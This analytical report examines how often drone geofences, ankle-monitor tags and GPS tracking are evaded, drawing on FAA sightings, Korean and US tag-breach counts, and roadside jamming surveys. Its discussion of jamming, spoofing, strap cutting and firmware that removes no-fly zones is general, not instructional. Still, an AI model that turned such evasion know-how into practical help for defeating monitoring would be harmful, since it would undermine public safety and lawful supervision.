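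Many drones still had no Remote ID. The US requirement took effect in September 2023, but the FAA held off enforcing it until March 2024. In April 2025, 50% of registrations under the rules for commercial and other non-recreational flying listed Remote ID equipment, compared with 31% of recreational registrations, according to figures the FAA gave ASSURE. These figures don't measure how many drones in the air were complying, and they leave out owners who never registered. The signal also has a short range, about three nautical miles in a city and seven in the countryside. ASSURE's sample therefore probably understates how many flights lack permission.

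Even so, its results show that flights without a matching approval were common while the hard blocks existed. DJI's restricted zones covered only part of the controlled airspace around an airport, so a pilot without permission could fly illegally in the rest without being blocked. ASSURE also recorded a drone that took off from a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute and passed over a federal prison and then a county jail. DJI's zones were meant to protect prisons, among other places, but the study doesn't include the drone's make or whether the flight had permission.

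### The 2025 removal as a natural experiment

DJI's decision to remove its blocks looks like a good natural experiment, meaning an event that changes one condition for reasons unrelated to a study, so that researchers can compare what happened before and after. DJI alone had most of the US market and removed the blocks on an announced date, and the FAA already had more than ten years of drone sighting reports, mainly from pilots and air traffic controllers.

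The obvious comparison is between the last months of 2024 and the spring of 2025, but it would be misleading, because people fly drones more in warm weather. Sightings rose from 403 in the last three months of 2018 to 714 in April to June 2019, an increase of 77% with DJI's blocks in place throughout. A fair comparison has to use the same months of different years. The counts up to 2019 in this table are sums of the monthly figures in Wallace and colleagues; the last two are the FAA's counts since the change:

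| April to June | FAA drone sightings | DJI's restricted zones |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 306 | Hard block |
| 2016 | 534 | Hard block |
| 2017 | 659 | Hard block |
| 2018 | 784 | Hard block |
| 2019 | 714 | Hard block |
| 2025 | 617 | Warning, once updated |
| 2026 | 601 | Warning, once updated |

Sightings in spring 2025, the first after the removal, were 21% below the 2018 figure. The 2026 total differed from the 2025 total by 16 reports, which is well within the range of chance. The strongest version of the critics' prediction was that incidents would certainly increase, and these totals show no surge beyond the levels of the late 2010s. A smaller rise is still possible, because sightings may have fallen between 2019 and the end of 2024 and then partly recovered. The same months of 2023 and 2024 would be a closer baseline.

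A closer baseline would not solve the main problems. A sighting report usually can't establish who made the drone, so it doesn't show whether DJI's software was involved. It also doesn't show whether the drone was in a formerly restricted zone. Many sightings are of drones far above or outside those zones, and removing the block would not directly affect them. If one sighting in 20 involved a DJI drone in a formerly blocked area and such flights doubled, the FAA would receive about 30 more reports in a quarter that would otherwise have 600. The quarterly total can vary by nearly that much by chance.

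Pilots also miss most drones. In one flight test that ASSURE cites, they spotted 13.6% of the hovering drones. Around Daytona Beach, the FAA received five sighting reports in the first nine months of 2024, while ASSURE's receivers recorded 161 flights above the maximum height for their grid square in a shorter period. The places with the most drone flights didn't predict where the sightings would be.

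Drone sighting reports can rise or fall even when the number of drones stays the same. NASA runs a separate database of confidential aviation safety reports, ASRS, and warns users that the reports might cover more than half of all events of a given kind or only a small fraction. An area can appear more dangerous just because more of its pilots know about the system. The FAA's sightings data has the same problem, since publicity about drones could lead more people to report them.

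The number of drone flights also matters, because if sightings stay level while flying increases, the risk per flight has fallen. The FAA surveys registered owners about how many flights they made in a year. Their answers could help estimate sightings per flight, but the survey can't cover people who never registered.

The FAA predicted that LAANC would reduce rule-breaking flights by at least 30% and lead to 450 fewer safety reports in six months. Yearly sightings instead rose 9% in 2018, after rising 20% in 2017. Wallace and colleagues could not tell whether LAANC had caused the slower growth.

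Counts from commercial sensors don't rely on human eyesight, but they depend on how many sensors a company has and where its customers put them. Dedrone detected 1,067,112 drone violations in the United States in 2023 and more than 900,000 in the first nine months of 2024, according to Sensors and Systems (2024). Every month of 2024 was higher than the same month of 2023. Detected violations were therefore rising before DJI removed its US blocks, so a further rise in 2025 would not by itself show that the removal was responsible.

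Wildfires offer another possible test of geofencing, because DJI used to add temporary blocks around some forest fires. Drones are nearly always unwelcome near firefighting aircraft, and crews have a strong reason to report them. But the number of incursions depends on how many fires burn near towns, which varies greatly from year to year, so yearly totals would have to be divided by the number of fires or firefighting flights. The collision between a drone and a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles on 9 January 2025 is poor evidence against the removal, because it happened four days before the US change.

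A better test would count flights inside the former restricted zones before and after the update, and compare DJI's drones with other brands over the same period. Warmer weather or a growing hobby should increase flights in both groups, whereas removing the block should increase DJI flights more. The researchers would also need the FAA's approval records, because some of the extra flights would be lawful ones that DJI's unlocking process used to delay. ASSURE plans a follow-on project, and its receivers have already recorded a year of flights from before the change. Researchers could also compare European countries, since DJI removed the blocks in France and Germany a year before some other EU countries.

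## Breach counts from ankle-monitoring programmes

Agencies that run ankle tags know roughly how many people wear them, so they can calculate a breach rate, unlike the researchers with sensors near airports. The published rates differ widely. Wearers in Charlotte, North Carolina, cut off about 23 tags a year for every 100 people monitored, while South Korea recorded about 0.4 damaged tags per 100. In Chicago and its suburbs, 8% of wearers were missing on one day in May 2026. Much of the difference comes from what each agency counted and whom it counted as a wearer.

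### South Korea's damaged tags

South Korea introduced satellite tags for sex offenders in 2008 and has since extended them to other groups, including murderers, robbers, stalkers and parolees. Its justice ministry counts the tags that wearers damage. The figures up to 2020 in this table come from Heo's *A 'Repeat Offender with 35 Convictions' Cut Off Electronic Ankle Bracelet*, and the last from Hyunju Park's *Another Electronic Ankle Bracelet Removed... Concerns Over Recurrence of Heinous Crimes*:

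| Year | Damaged tags | Year | Damaged tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1 | 2015 | 11 |
| 2009 | 5 | 2016 | 18 |
| 2010 | 10 | 2017 | 11 |
| 2011 | 12 | 2018 | 23 |
| 2012 | 12 | 2019 | 21 |
| 2013 | 6 | 2020 | 13 |
| 2014 | 9 | 2021 | 19 |

The 2021 count works out to 0.39 damaged tags per 100 wearers, using the 4,847 wearers that Kim Hyung-min's *Ministry of Justice Launches Rapid Investigation Team to Prevent Recidivism* gives for July of that year. Baek's *Making Electronic Ankle Bracelets Smaller and Lighter* gives a similar figure, about 4,800, for May. Lim's *Convicted Criminal Who Killed Two Women While Fleeing* reports 8,166 people monitored as of July, which would lower the rate to 0.23, but it also says that 281 staff were responsible for 17.3 people each, or about 4,860 in total. The 8,166 is probably a running total of everyone monitored over a longer period.

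By 2021 the ministry had reinforced the tag's material six times. In 2019 it combined the ankle piece and a separate portable tracker into one unit and tripled the thickness of the strap's metal insert. In 2022 it was planning a tag for high-risk wearers with 15 inner layers of metal instead of seven. Wearers have cut through every version so far, although some attempts fail.

The stronger straps may have helped. The staffing figures for 2016 imply about 2,700 wearers, so that year's 18 cases come to 0.67 per 100 wearers. The rate in 2021 was about 40% lower. But with fewer than 20 cases in each year, chance could plausibly produce a fall of that size. The count had also already dropped to 11 in 2017, before the 2019 redesign. The wearers changed too, because a 2020 legal amendment allowed the ministry to tag all parolees, who may be less inclined to run than the offenders it tagged before.

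### Why another report gives 200 cases a year

Han and Kim also cite the justice ministry in *Wearing an Electronic Bracelet, Sexually Assaulting an Elementary Student*, but they give a figure of about 200 damage cases a year. The ministry's other count is only 171 for all of 2008 to 2021.

The two figures seem to describe different stages of a case. Han and Kim's 200 are cases reported to the police for investigation, while the smaller figure is the number of offenders who damaged the ankle tag itself. Han and Kim give no breakdown, but the police reports could include failed attempts, damage that turned out to be accidental, or damage to other equipment. Before the 2019 redesign, wearers had to look after a portable tracker and a home unit as well as the ankle piece.

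A recent prosecution shows how these categories can be confused. Cho Doo-soon, a convicted sex offender, damaged his home monitoring unit twice in 2025. *Recent electronic tracker damage case raises concerns over sex offender monitoring* (Park Ung, 2026), which relies on indictments and court rulings, reports that one incident counted only as an attempt because the unit kept working. But *GPS Bracelet Violations Send Jo Doo-soon Back to Prison* (2026), a summary of the same case on the legal blog Korean Law Demystified!, lists the charge as damage to the ankle bracelet. Someone counting damaged tags from the summary would include a case in which the tag was intact.

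### Broken curfews

Later ministry figures, reported in October 2026, cover violations of wearers' conditions rather than damaged tags. In the first seven months of 2026, tag wearers committed 599 recorded violations, according to Kim Da-un (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24. Of these, 590 were curfew violations, five involved entering a forbidden area and four involved approaching a protected person. At that pace, the year's total would be about 1,030, or 20 for every 100 of the 5,273 wearers, which is about 50 times the rate of damaged tags in 2021. A wearer can break curfew without interfering with the tag, so few of these breaches are likely to be defeats.

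The curfew figures also appear to have jumped. Park Ung gives 593 violations for 2022, 505 for 2023, 444 for 2024 and 451 for 2025, so the first seven months of 2026 exceeded the total for 2025. Park's article is about sex offenders, and its figures may leave out other wearers, which could explain the difference. However, the two rarer kinds of violation were about as frequent in both sets of figures, and they should have been less frequent in Park's figures if those covered a much smaller group. Curfew violations may therefore have increased, or officers may have begun to record more of them.

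### Why Charlotte's rate is so much higher

Around 2017, police in Charlotte were tracking about 350 people in any given month, and about 80 a year cut off their tags, according to WFAE's *Electronic Monitors Easy To Remove, But Capture Imminent*. The rate is:

*removals per 100 wearers a year = 100 × removals in the year ÷ average number of wearers*

This gives 23 for Charlotte, nearly 60 times South Korea's 0.39. If the doubtful count of 8,166 Korean wearers were used, Charlotte's figure would be about 100 times South Korea's.

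Charlotte's result is not unusual. For *More than 200 electronic supervision anklets illegally removed since 2021*, Mackin (2023) obtained figures for the Canadian province of British Columbia under its freedom of information law. Wearers removed 201 tags without permission between April 2021 and early November 2023. The average daily number of wearers rose from 250 in 2021 to 339 in 2023. Allowing for that growth, the rate was about 26 removals per 100 wearers a year.

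**Definitions** could explain anywhere from none of the gap to a factor of ten. If we used the 200 cases reported to the Korean police and assumed about 4,800 wearers, South Korea's rate would be 4.2 per 100, and Charlotte's would be only five or six times as high. This adjustment is probably too generous, because Charlotte counted tags that wearers had cut off, while the Korean police reports may include many tags that stayed on.

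The strap must matter too. Charlotte's is a hard rubber band. Bruce Edwards, an officer in the monitoring unit, said the police could have had one that wearers couldn't remove, but paramedics need to be able to cut it. People can remove an easily cut strap on impulse. One woman took hers off because she wanted to get high and thought the tag would stop working properly if she took it apart. A metal insert would probably have stopped her, but it would do less to stop someone who had planned an escape and brought tools. We can't tell from South Korea's record how much the metal contributes, because the only comparison is between thinner and thicker metal, not between metal and rubber.

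Most of Charlotte's wearers were on bond, waiting for their cases to be decided. Edwards said they typically removed their tags when something was about to change, such as when a trial was near or a lawyer had just told them to expect prison. Many Korean wearers have already served their sentences and have no such date ahead of them. But British Columbia's programme includes people under house arrest and probation orders, and its removal rate is about the same as Charlotte's, so awaiting trial is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

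Penalties are harder to compare. In Charlotte, cutting the strap was a misdemeanour and destroying the electronic box was a felony. Edwards said that everyone who had cut off a tag ended up back in jail, most within hours or a day or two. In South Korea, Cho received eight months in prison for four curfew violations and the damage to his home unit. Kim Hyung-min's *If an Electronic Ankle Bracelet is Cut and the Wearer Flees* reports that since January 2023 the ministry has also published the identity of anyone who cuts off a tag and flees, whatever their original crime. That rule came too late to explain the low rate in 2021. A defendant who expects years in prison also has less to lose from an extra misdemeanour than a Korean wearer living at home has from a new penalty.

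If definitions account for the full factor of ten, differences in straps, wearers and penalties together account for the remaining factor of five or six. The counts can't separate these three effects. An agency could measure the strap's effect by fitting a stronger strap to randomly chosen wearers and comparing their removal rate with that of its other wearers.

An annual rate also doesn't account for how long people wear their tags. If a typical Charlotte defendant wore one for four months, the 350 places would serve 1,050 people a year, and 80 removals would mean that about 8% of them cut off a tag. A Korean offender with a ten-year order, at 0.39% a year, would have about a 4% chance of damaging the tag. Charlotte's rate is nearly 60 times Korea's per year, but would be only about twice as high per person. The four months is an assumption, and many Korean orders are shorter than ten years,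 but a court deciding whether to tag a particular defendant would want the figure per person.

### Missing wearers in Cook County

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, monitors people awaiting trial. On 8 May 2026, 246 of the 3,048 people in the programme (8.1%) were "AWOL", or absent without leave. The share had been 4% before the court changed its rules on 28 January.

Under the old rules, an absence counted as a major violation and appeared in the AWOL figures only if it lasted at least 48 hours. The threshold is now three hours. Judges also began to review violations at weekends, so a case that arises on a Friday night no longer has to wait. The Circuit Court of Cook County (2026) attributes the increase to better detection rather than worse behaviour, noting that the total number of alarms did not rise correspondingly.

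The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The most common problem in the programme is a low battery, so routine alarms could easily hide a real increase in absconding. If 3,000 wearers set off one alarm each in a week, another 120 people going missing would add only 4% to the total. Counting alarms by type would be a much better test.

The effect of the threshold is also less simple than it looks. The AWOL share is a snapshot of who is missing at one moment, and it depends on how long they stay missing as well as on how many go:

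*people missing = new cases per day × average days each case stays open*

A count of 245 missing people could come from five new cases a day that each stay open for 49 days, or from 49 new cases a day that each stay open for five. If people left the list as soon as they came home, lowering the threshold would add only those who had been gone for between three and 48 hours when the count was taken. If each absence lasted a day, roughly 140 wearers would have to disappear every day to add about 120 people to the count. The threshold could have a much larger effect if each violation led to an arrest warrant and the person stayed on the list until the warrant was resolved, because a short absence could then keep someone on the list for weeks.

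Published descriptions differ on who the list includes. The court's definition covers people who are out of their approved area for three hours or more during curfew, people whose battery has run down and people whose tag has lost contact for some other reason. The Washington Times (2026) describes the same 246 people as having active warrants and no longer wearing their devices. Someone at home with a flat battery would be AWOL under the court's definition but not under the newspaper's. CBS News, in *Nearly one-third of people AWOL from electronic monitoring in Cook County*, uses a definition close to the court's and adds people who have cut off their tags. None of these accounts breaks down the 246 by cause, so the total can't show how many people defeated their monitors.

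Later figures are higher:

| Date | Share AWOL | Number of people | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 January 2026 | 4% | Not given | 48 hours |
| 8 May 2026 | 8.1% | 246 of 3,048 | 3 hours |
| 1 June 2026 | About 10% | Of just over 3,000 | 3 hours |
| Later in 2026, according to the county's chief prosecutor | 10–12% | Over 300 of about 3,200 | 3 hours |

The last two figures come from The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. The threshold did not change between May and June, so it can't directly explain the second increase. Open warrants may still have been accumulating under the new rules, or more people may have been absconding.

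The prosecutor, Eileen O'Neill Burke, argues that the monitoring system is broken. A group that campaigns against cash bail accused her of misusing the facts in the Coalition to End Money Bond's *State's Attorney Burke Obscures the Facts to Attack Pretrial Release* (2026). The missing share is a poor measure of how well the tags work, because it also depends on how quickly the police make arrests. Charlotte's 80 removals a year would produce a tiny missing share if the police found each person within two days:

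*80 × 2 ÷ 365 = 0.44 people missing on an average day*

That is 0.1% of Charlotte's wearers. Even if each search took ten days on average, the share would be only 0.6%. By this measure Charlotte looks far better than Cook County, although the number of tags its wearers cut off in a year was nearly a quarter of the number of wearers.

### People without a tag in England and Wales

The number of wearers can also be uncertain. The British Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload* counts people "assigned with" monitoring equipment in England and Wales. There were 27,861 on 30 June 2026, down from 28,847 two months earlier. The ministry's older series, *Electronic Monitoring MI Publication, England and Wales* (2025), counted people "fitted" with a device, and there were 23,977 on 2 June 2025. The newer series starts four weeks after that date, with 25,533.

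The difference is 1,556 people, or 6% of the larger number. The two figures are for different dates and the caseload may have grown in between, so the difference isn't a reliable count of people who had been assigned a tag but weren't wearing one. The ministry also warns that its newer figures are not directly comparable with those it published before June 2025, because it changed both the definition and the method it uses to classify someone as tagged.

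A person who never receives a tag can't set off an alert. If courts order tags for 1,000 people, the contractor fits 900 of them, and 90 of those 900 people break their curfew, the programme will report a breach rate of 10%. If half of the 100 untagged people also break their curfew, the monitoring centre will have no record of those 50 breaches, and the true rate among people under orders will be 14%. A contractor that failed to tag the people who were hardest to find could even appear to have improved compliance, because those people would drop out of the count.

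The rate also depends on who is tagged. On 31 March 2026, 37% of the caseload were people released from prison, 34% were on court bail, 15% were under immigration orders and 14% were serving community or suspended sentences, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *NUMBER OF INDIVIDUALS ELECTRONICALLY TAGGED RISES 2% TO 28,687*. If people on bail remove tags more often than people under immigration orders, the national rate could rise just because courts tagged more people on bail. A useful breach table would therefore list each group separately, with the number ordered to wear a tag, the number fitted with one and the violations by type.

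A breach count can mislead even more when it is given without the number of people monitored. In New Zealand, 832 people absconded from electronically monitored bail in 2024, compared with 64 in 2015 (Dunn, 2025, *New figures show electronic bail violations 13 times higher than previous decade*). The count was 13 times as high, but the risk per person rose by that much only if the number of people on monitored bail stayed the same. If four times as many people had been on monitored bail, the rate would have been about three times as high.

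### How many alerts are real

Even a programme with an accurate count of its wearers has to pick out the real breaches from a much larger number of alerts. Suppose that it has 3,000 wearers, each tag sends one false alert a week, and five people commit a breach that week. If every breach also sets off one alert, then:

*share of alerts that are real = 5 ÷ (5 + 3,000) = 0.17%*

An officer would have to check about 600 alerts to find one breach. If the manufacturer eliminated nine out of ten false alerts, only 1.6% of the remaining alerts would be real breaches. Breaches are so rare that false alerts far outnumber them even when a tag produces only one false alert a week, which is not a bad record.

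Published figures from South Korea suggest that the assumed number of alerts is too low. The country's two monitoring centres handle about 13,000 alarms a day, or nine a minute, according to Asia Economy's *I Can See the Location of Electronic Anklet Wearers Myself*. With 5,273 wearers, that is about 17 alarms per person per week. Not all of them are false, since the total includes alarms from what the report calls simple movement, in which the tag may be working exactly as intended. Few lead to a recorded violation:

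| Stage | Published figure | Approximate number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms at the monitoring centres | 13,000 a day | 4.7 million |
| Alarms passed to probation offices | 7,000–8,000 a month | 84,000–96,000 |
| Visits by officers after an alarm | Over 10,000 a year | Over 10,000 |
| Recorded violations | 599 in seven months of 2026 | 1,030 |

About one alarm in 50 reaches a probation office, and there is one recorded violation for every 4,600 alarms. The second ratio only roughly indicates the false-alarm rate, because one violation can set off several alarms and officers may deal with a short absence by telephone without recording it. The figures also come from two reports and don't all cover the same months. But even if officers recorded only one real breach in ten, there would be about 460 alarms per breach.

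The first stage of sorting makes the work manageable. When a tagged stalker approaches a victim, for example, staff at the centre first telephone the stalker. If nobody answers, they check nearby street cameras and can then send a team. After sorting, probation offices receive about 1.4 alarms per wearer per month, close to the two or three that US federal officers have to investigate. But Kim Hyung-min reported that officers went to the scene immediately in only 18.4% of cases in the five years before the ministry set up rapid investigation teams in 2021.

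Sorting can only help with breaches that set off an alarm. When Cho smashed the antenna of his home unit, its mobile signal weakened sharply, but an officer discovered the damage only six days later, during a home inspection. Sending an officer to every home with a weak signal would uncover such damage sooner, but weak signals usually have innocent causes, so it would also add many more false alarms to the 13,000 the centre already handles each day.

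Sorting alerts by type helps. In the example with 3,000 wearers, suppose 15 of the 3,000 false alerts are strap alerts and three of the five real breaches involve a cut strap. Then three of the 18 strap alerts are real (17%), compared with two of the other 2,987 alerts (0.07%). An agency with few officers could send someone to every strap alert and check the rest by telephone. Sorting by duration, as the probation officers in Syracuse did, can filter out strap alerts along with the rest.

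## How often jamming, spoofing and altered firmware turn up in use

An officer who follows up a strap alert can inspect the strap, but jamming may leave only a gap in the record that looks like an ordinary loss of signal. Breach counts from monitoring programmes therefore can't show how often wearers use jamming. Most of the field evidence comes from people working on other problems, such as engineers who listen for radio interference beside roads and airlines whose aircraft lose their position. This evidence is fairly good for jamming but sparse for spoofing. Modified drone firmware is publicly documented, but there is no reliable count of how often it is used.

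### Jammers on the road

STRIKE3, a project funded by the European Union, monitored interference with satellite navigation for three years from February 2016 and recorded more than 450,000 events, according to *Radio-Frequency Interference Considerations for Utility of the Galileo E6 Signal* (2023). Few of them seem to have involved anyone trying to avoid being tracked. According to the project's own summary, CORDIS's *Standardisation of GNSS Threat reporting and Receiver testing through International Knowledge Exchange*, the vast majority of events across its network of 50 sites in 20 countries were weak, short and harmless to GPS tracking, and unintentional interference was much more common than intentional.

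RNT Foundation's *Europe Finding Lots of GPS Jammers* (2018) reported that the most common type of interference midway through the project was a broad hiss, which the researchers attributed mainly to other radio equipment and electrical generation. A later monitoring network in Trondheim, Norway, kept detecting a strong signal that the authorities traced to at least three faulty Wi-Fi routers, all the same model.

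Many small jammers transmit a "chirp", a tone that sweeps repeatedly across the satellite band, which helps engineers to distinguish them from background noise. During one week in late 2016, a monitor at a power substation recorded 39 chirp jammers, 16% of the total, and 205 other events (STRIKE3, 2016). RNT Foundation's *Europe Finding Jammers Everywhere* (2016) reported that a monitor in a capital city recorded 1,185 events of all kinds that week, and one at a major airport recorded 413. The lowest count, 179, came from a motorway that used satellite positioning to charge tolls, where drivers had a financial reason to jam. This shows that a high event count isn't a good guide to motive, although one week at one site is too little to show that drivers there rarely jammed.

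The project also measured interference at eight airports for 30 days each. It detected almost 21,000 events and judged 1,141 of them (about 5%) to be deliberate, according to RNT Foundation's *‘8 Airports + 30 Days = 4,243 GPS Denial Events’* (2018). The 4,243 events in the title are those that denied satellite navigation to a receiver. At least 3,102 of these (73%) were not judged deliberate, since only 1,141 events were. "Denied" may be meant loosely, because CORDIS mentions only "many hundreds" of events that caused a complete loss of positioning.

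Britain's SENTINEL project used 20 roadside monitors to look for jammers in vehicles. One monitor recorded more than 60 incidents in six months, according to the BBC's *Sentinel project research reveals UK GPS jammer use* (2012). Charles Curry of Chronos Technology, the company that led the project, estimated that there were 50 to 450 occurrences a day across the UK. He thought most involved small portable jammers with a range of 200 to 300 metres. The evidence that the jammers were in vehicles was circumstantial. The German broadcaster DW reported that monitors near main roads picked up interference, sometimes several times a day, while those in quiet places picked up none.

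Marshall (2017), an engineer at Chronos, reports that two fixed SENTINEL sites later recorded almost five events a day each. At that rate, fewer than a hundred such sites would be enough to reach the highest national estimate from 2012. Either that estimate was too low or the later sensors also picked up a lot of interference that did not come from jammers.

Chronos also ran a trial at a British container port, where its sensor at a secondary gate made 420 detections in 74 working days. About 2,000 vehicles used the gate each day, so there was about one detection for every 350 vehicles. The daily average rose from six to ten after Chronos improved its detection software, which shows how much the measured rate depends on the equipment.

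One flatbed truck set off the sensor every day or two. When it was stopped, the driver did not seem to know what a jammer was, and there was no obvious jammer on board. The truck's owner had fitted it with a tracker, and Chronos suspected that a faulty installation was making the tracker's antenna broadcast noise. At that rate, the truck would have caused between 37 and 74 of the 420 detections over the 74 days. Investigators who treated every detection as an attempt to avoid tracking would have counted this driver as the port's worst offender.

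| Survey | Events | Evidence of deliberate jamming |
|---|---|---|
| STRIKE3, power substation, one week in 2016 | 244 | 39 chirp jammers (16%) |
| STRIKE3, eight airports, 30 days each | Almost 21,000 | 1,141 judged deliberate (5%) |
| SENTINEL, city site, 1,246 days in 2013–2017 | 5,732 | Vehicle jammers suspected |
| SENTINEL, site near an airport, 1,461 days in 2013–2017 | 6,962 | Vehicle jammers suspected |
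| Chronos, port gate, 74 days in 2017 | 420 | Vehicle jammers suspected; one frequent source probably a faulty tracker |

People at work were the main users of the probable jammers that researchers found. *RFI Monitoring of GNSS Signals on Norwegian Highways* (2020) found interference of all kinds spread fairly evenly across types of vehicle, but the likely deliberate jammers were mainly in trucks and vans, often with a company logo. The number of likely jammers rose between 2013 and 2018 and fell in 2019, possibly because Norwegian news coverage had made drivers more aware that jamming was illegal. *Lutter contre les brouillages des systèmes de navigation par satellite* (2021), by the French radio spectrum agency ANFR, reports that the people using the jammers the agency discovered were often workers avoiding an employer's tracker and sometimes criminals.

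### The driver at Newark

In the best-known case of this kind, a man driving a company pickup truck in New Jersey used a jammer to block his employer's tracker. The jammer also interfered with a system under test at Newark Liberty International Airport that was meant to give landing aircraft more precise satellite positions. On 4 August 2012, a day after the Federal Aviation Administration complained, an officer from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, traced the interference to the truck. The driver handed over the jammer and later lost his job, according to Inside GNSS's *FCC Fines Operator of GPS Jammer That Affected Newark Airport GBAS*.

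The FCC proposed a fine of $31,875. Under a settlement described in CommLawBlog's *Justice for Jersey Jetway GPS Jammer* (2016), the driver admitted the violation and agreed to pay $2,360 in instalments. He would owe the rest only if he broke the jamming rules again within three years.

The quick arrest was unusual. The authorities took from March 2009 to April 2011 to find another jammer, which a trucker was using on the nearby turnpike. After the 2012 case, the airport still had about five interference events a day from passing vehicles, mostly on weekdays. Only a couple of events, including the one in August 2012, had seriously affected the landing system.

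CommLawBlog's *Man Fined for Jamming Airport Navigation Gear* (2013) points out that the jammer presumably hid the truck from the driver's employer. The case is on record because the jammer caused interference at the airport. If the driver had worked 20 miles away, it might have hidden his movements for years without anyone reporting it.

### Aircraft that lose their position

GPS interference with aircraft has become much more common, but most of the growth has little to do with people avoiding trackers. In 2025 aircraft lost GPS an estimated 59 times per 1,000 flights, up from 31 in 2022, according to airline data in Business Today's *IATA sounds alert on GPS jamming spike* (2025). According to a risk assessment by IATA, the airlines' international trade association, the 2025 rate was slightly higher than in 2024, and airlines might still report more losses from 2025 (IATA, 2026). Reports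 of jamming rose 67% from 2023 to 2025, and reports of spoofing rose 193%, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026).

The main causes are military. Nick Careen, a senior IATA executive, said the incidents began in the Middle East and spread to Eastern Europe with the war in Ukraine. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that more than 700 flights in the Gulf's air corridors had experienced suspected spoofing by March 2026. Some interference comes from orbit. *Chasing Lightning* (2026) identified 75 days with high-power interference events, nearly all of which affected the Baltic region most. ESA's *No signal left behind* reports that researchers traced powerful interference over Europe, Greenland and Canada to a Russian military satellite system.

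A portable jammer with a range of a few hundred metres could affect an aircraft just before landing, but it can't explain an airliner losing GPS at cruising altitude. For *GNSS interference along a highway near an aircraft approach lane* (2025), Austrian researchers put six receivers along a motorway that aircraft cross at a height of only 200 metres, and in five months they recorded events that could endanger aviation. In a 2019 case from Norwegian police work, two truck drivers who were jamming their own receivers disturbed an air ambulance on its approach to a hospital near Oslo, according to *Jamming*, an article from Norway's defence research institute, FFI.

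Counts of GPS interference vary by source, even within one small country. BB.LV's *In a year, the number of GPS interferences in the Latvian sky* (2026) reports that Latvia's air traffic agency recorded 1,276 cases in 2025, up from 820 in 2024 and 26 in 2022. The country's aviation regulator, the CAA, received 694 reports for 2025, according to its *Civil aviation safety occurrence reports declined 2025*. The two bodies also differ on the pattern over the year. The regulator lists December among the months with the sharpest increases, but the air traffic agency counted only 48 cases that month, less than half its monthly average.

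For an agency that runs ankle tags, military interference mainly causes false alarms. A transmitter hundreds of kilometres away could make a tag near the Baltic lose its position, and the officer would have no particular reason to suspect the wearer.

### Spoofing by wearers and hobby pilots

The aviation figures show that spoofing is now common, but they don't involve anyone trying to get past a geofence or a curfew. The personal evasion described in the road surveys is jamming. The surveys document no case of a tag wearer or hobby drone pilot crossing a boundary by spoofing a satellite signal, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

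The closest thing to a lead is a presentation from a company that sells jammer detectors. Curry (2019) lists offender tagging among criminals' reasons for interfering with positioning, with the comment "System thinks they are at home!" The list contains no cases or numbers, and it appears under a heading about privacy that describes the method as mainly jamming. Curry associates spoofing with other users, including taxi fraudsters and states.

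According to FFI, Norwegian truck drivers jam their receivers to trick the systems that register when a truck is moving, which are meant to enforce rest breaks. This comes closer to spoofing in the broader sense of giving an overseer a false record. If the system treats a missing position as a parked truck, the driver can falsify the record by jamming alone, without imitating a satellite. A tag that reports a lost position as a fault would not have this weakness, even if it couldn't identify the cause.

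The lack of cases is weak evidence that spoofing is rare. A roadside monitor detects strong interference near the road and might never receive a false signal intended for one tag. A successful spoof would also leave the monitoring centre with an ordinary-looking record of someone at home, which nobody would have a reason to investigate. But there are good reasons to expect few cases. The Texas experiments showed that controlling a receiver with false signals takes skill, and most people who want to break a curfew or fly in a restricted zone have an easier way to do it.

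### Modified drone software

A market in modified software for DJI's drones became public around 2017. Hobbyists exchanged ways to alter the drones, and at least one business sold modifications that removed no-fly zones and height limits. DJI released updates to close the flaws, withdrew older versions of its firmware and began paying researchers who reported security problems. Several years later, the team at Bochum still found a way to override the geofence.

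The most extensive known use of altered firmware has been in Russia's war in Ukraine, where both armies fly large numbers of consumer drones. Developers on the Russian side have distributed firmware that lifts DJI's restrictions and makes it harder for the enemy to locate the pilot. DJI suspended its business in both countries in April 2022 and said it opposed military use of its products, but its drones kept reaching the front through other sellers.

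The war shows that altered firmware can work on a large scale, but wartime use is almost no guide to how often hobby pilots use it. A soldier has technicians to prepare the drone, doesn't have to worry about a fine and may be killed if the drone reveals where he is. A hobbyist has to find the software, trust a stranger's code on an expensive aircraft and risk losing the warranty, perhaps for a single flight.

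Nobody has a good way to count the civilian cases. The detector at Tampa could have missed any drone altered to hide its identification signal. Sales figures for modifications would not give a reliable count either, because some people share them for free and some buyers never fly anywhere forbidden. Incident records usually describe what a drone did, not the software it was running. *SoK*, a review of drone security (Nassi, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019), sorts threats from drones into privacy, physical attacks, crime and cyber attacks. A drone that smuggles goods into a prison yard counts as crime in this scheme whether its pilot altered the firmware, bought a brand without a geofence or ignored a warning.

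A fall in the number of modified drones near airports would be hard to interpret, because DJI's switch from blocking flights to warning pilots has removed one reason to modify them.

### Why successful evasion is undercounted

Jamming usually gets recorded when it affects someone other than the user. The Newark driver and the two Norwegian truckers disturbed aviation systems. ESA's *NAVISP jamming monitors being used to apprehend offenders* (2021) describes another Norwegian case, in which the authorities fined someone whose jammer was close to an air ambulance base. When a jammer affects only its owner's tracker, no third party is disrupted and led to complain. The employer or monitoring centre sees a lost signal and may blame faulty equipment, which is often the cause.

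Victims may not recognise jamming either. The French spectrum agency receives between 1,400 and 1,800 reports of radio interference a year, covering all sources and all radio services. Gabay (2026), in *Brouilleur GPS, lampe UV défaillante, robot tondeuse non conforme*, says these are only a small part of the total, because many organisations that depend on radio links don't monitor them for interference.

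The surveys can also overcount users, because a sensor that can't recognise individual devices would record the same number of events whether a few drivers passed often or many passed once. Newark's rate of five events each weekday comes to about 1,300 a year. A commuter who passes the airport twice each working day with a jammer switched on produces about 520 events a year, so three such drivers could more than account for the total. The total could also come from 1,300 drivers who each passed once, which would mean jamming was far more widespread.

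For vehicles, the port trial allows a rough range. If every detection was a deliberate jammer, one passing vehicle in 350 had one switched on. If only 5% were deliberate, the share that STRIKE3 found at airports, the rate was about one in 6,500:

*420 × 1,141 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 23 jammers in 148,000 vehicle passes*

The lower figure is probably too low. STRIKE3 counted a lot of faint background noise that the port's sensor would not have counted, so a larger share of the port's detections may have been jammers. The range also applies only to traffic at a commercial port, where many drivers have an employer's tracker to avoid, so it can't be transferred to ankle tags or drones.

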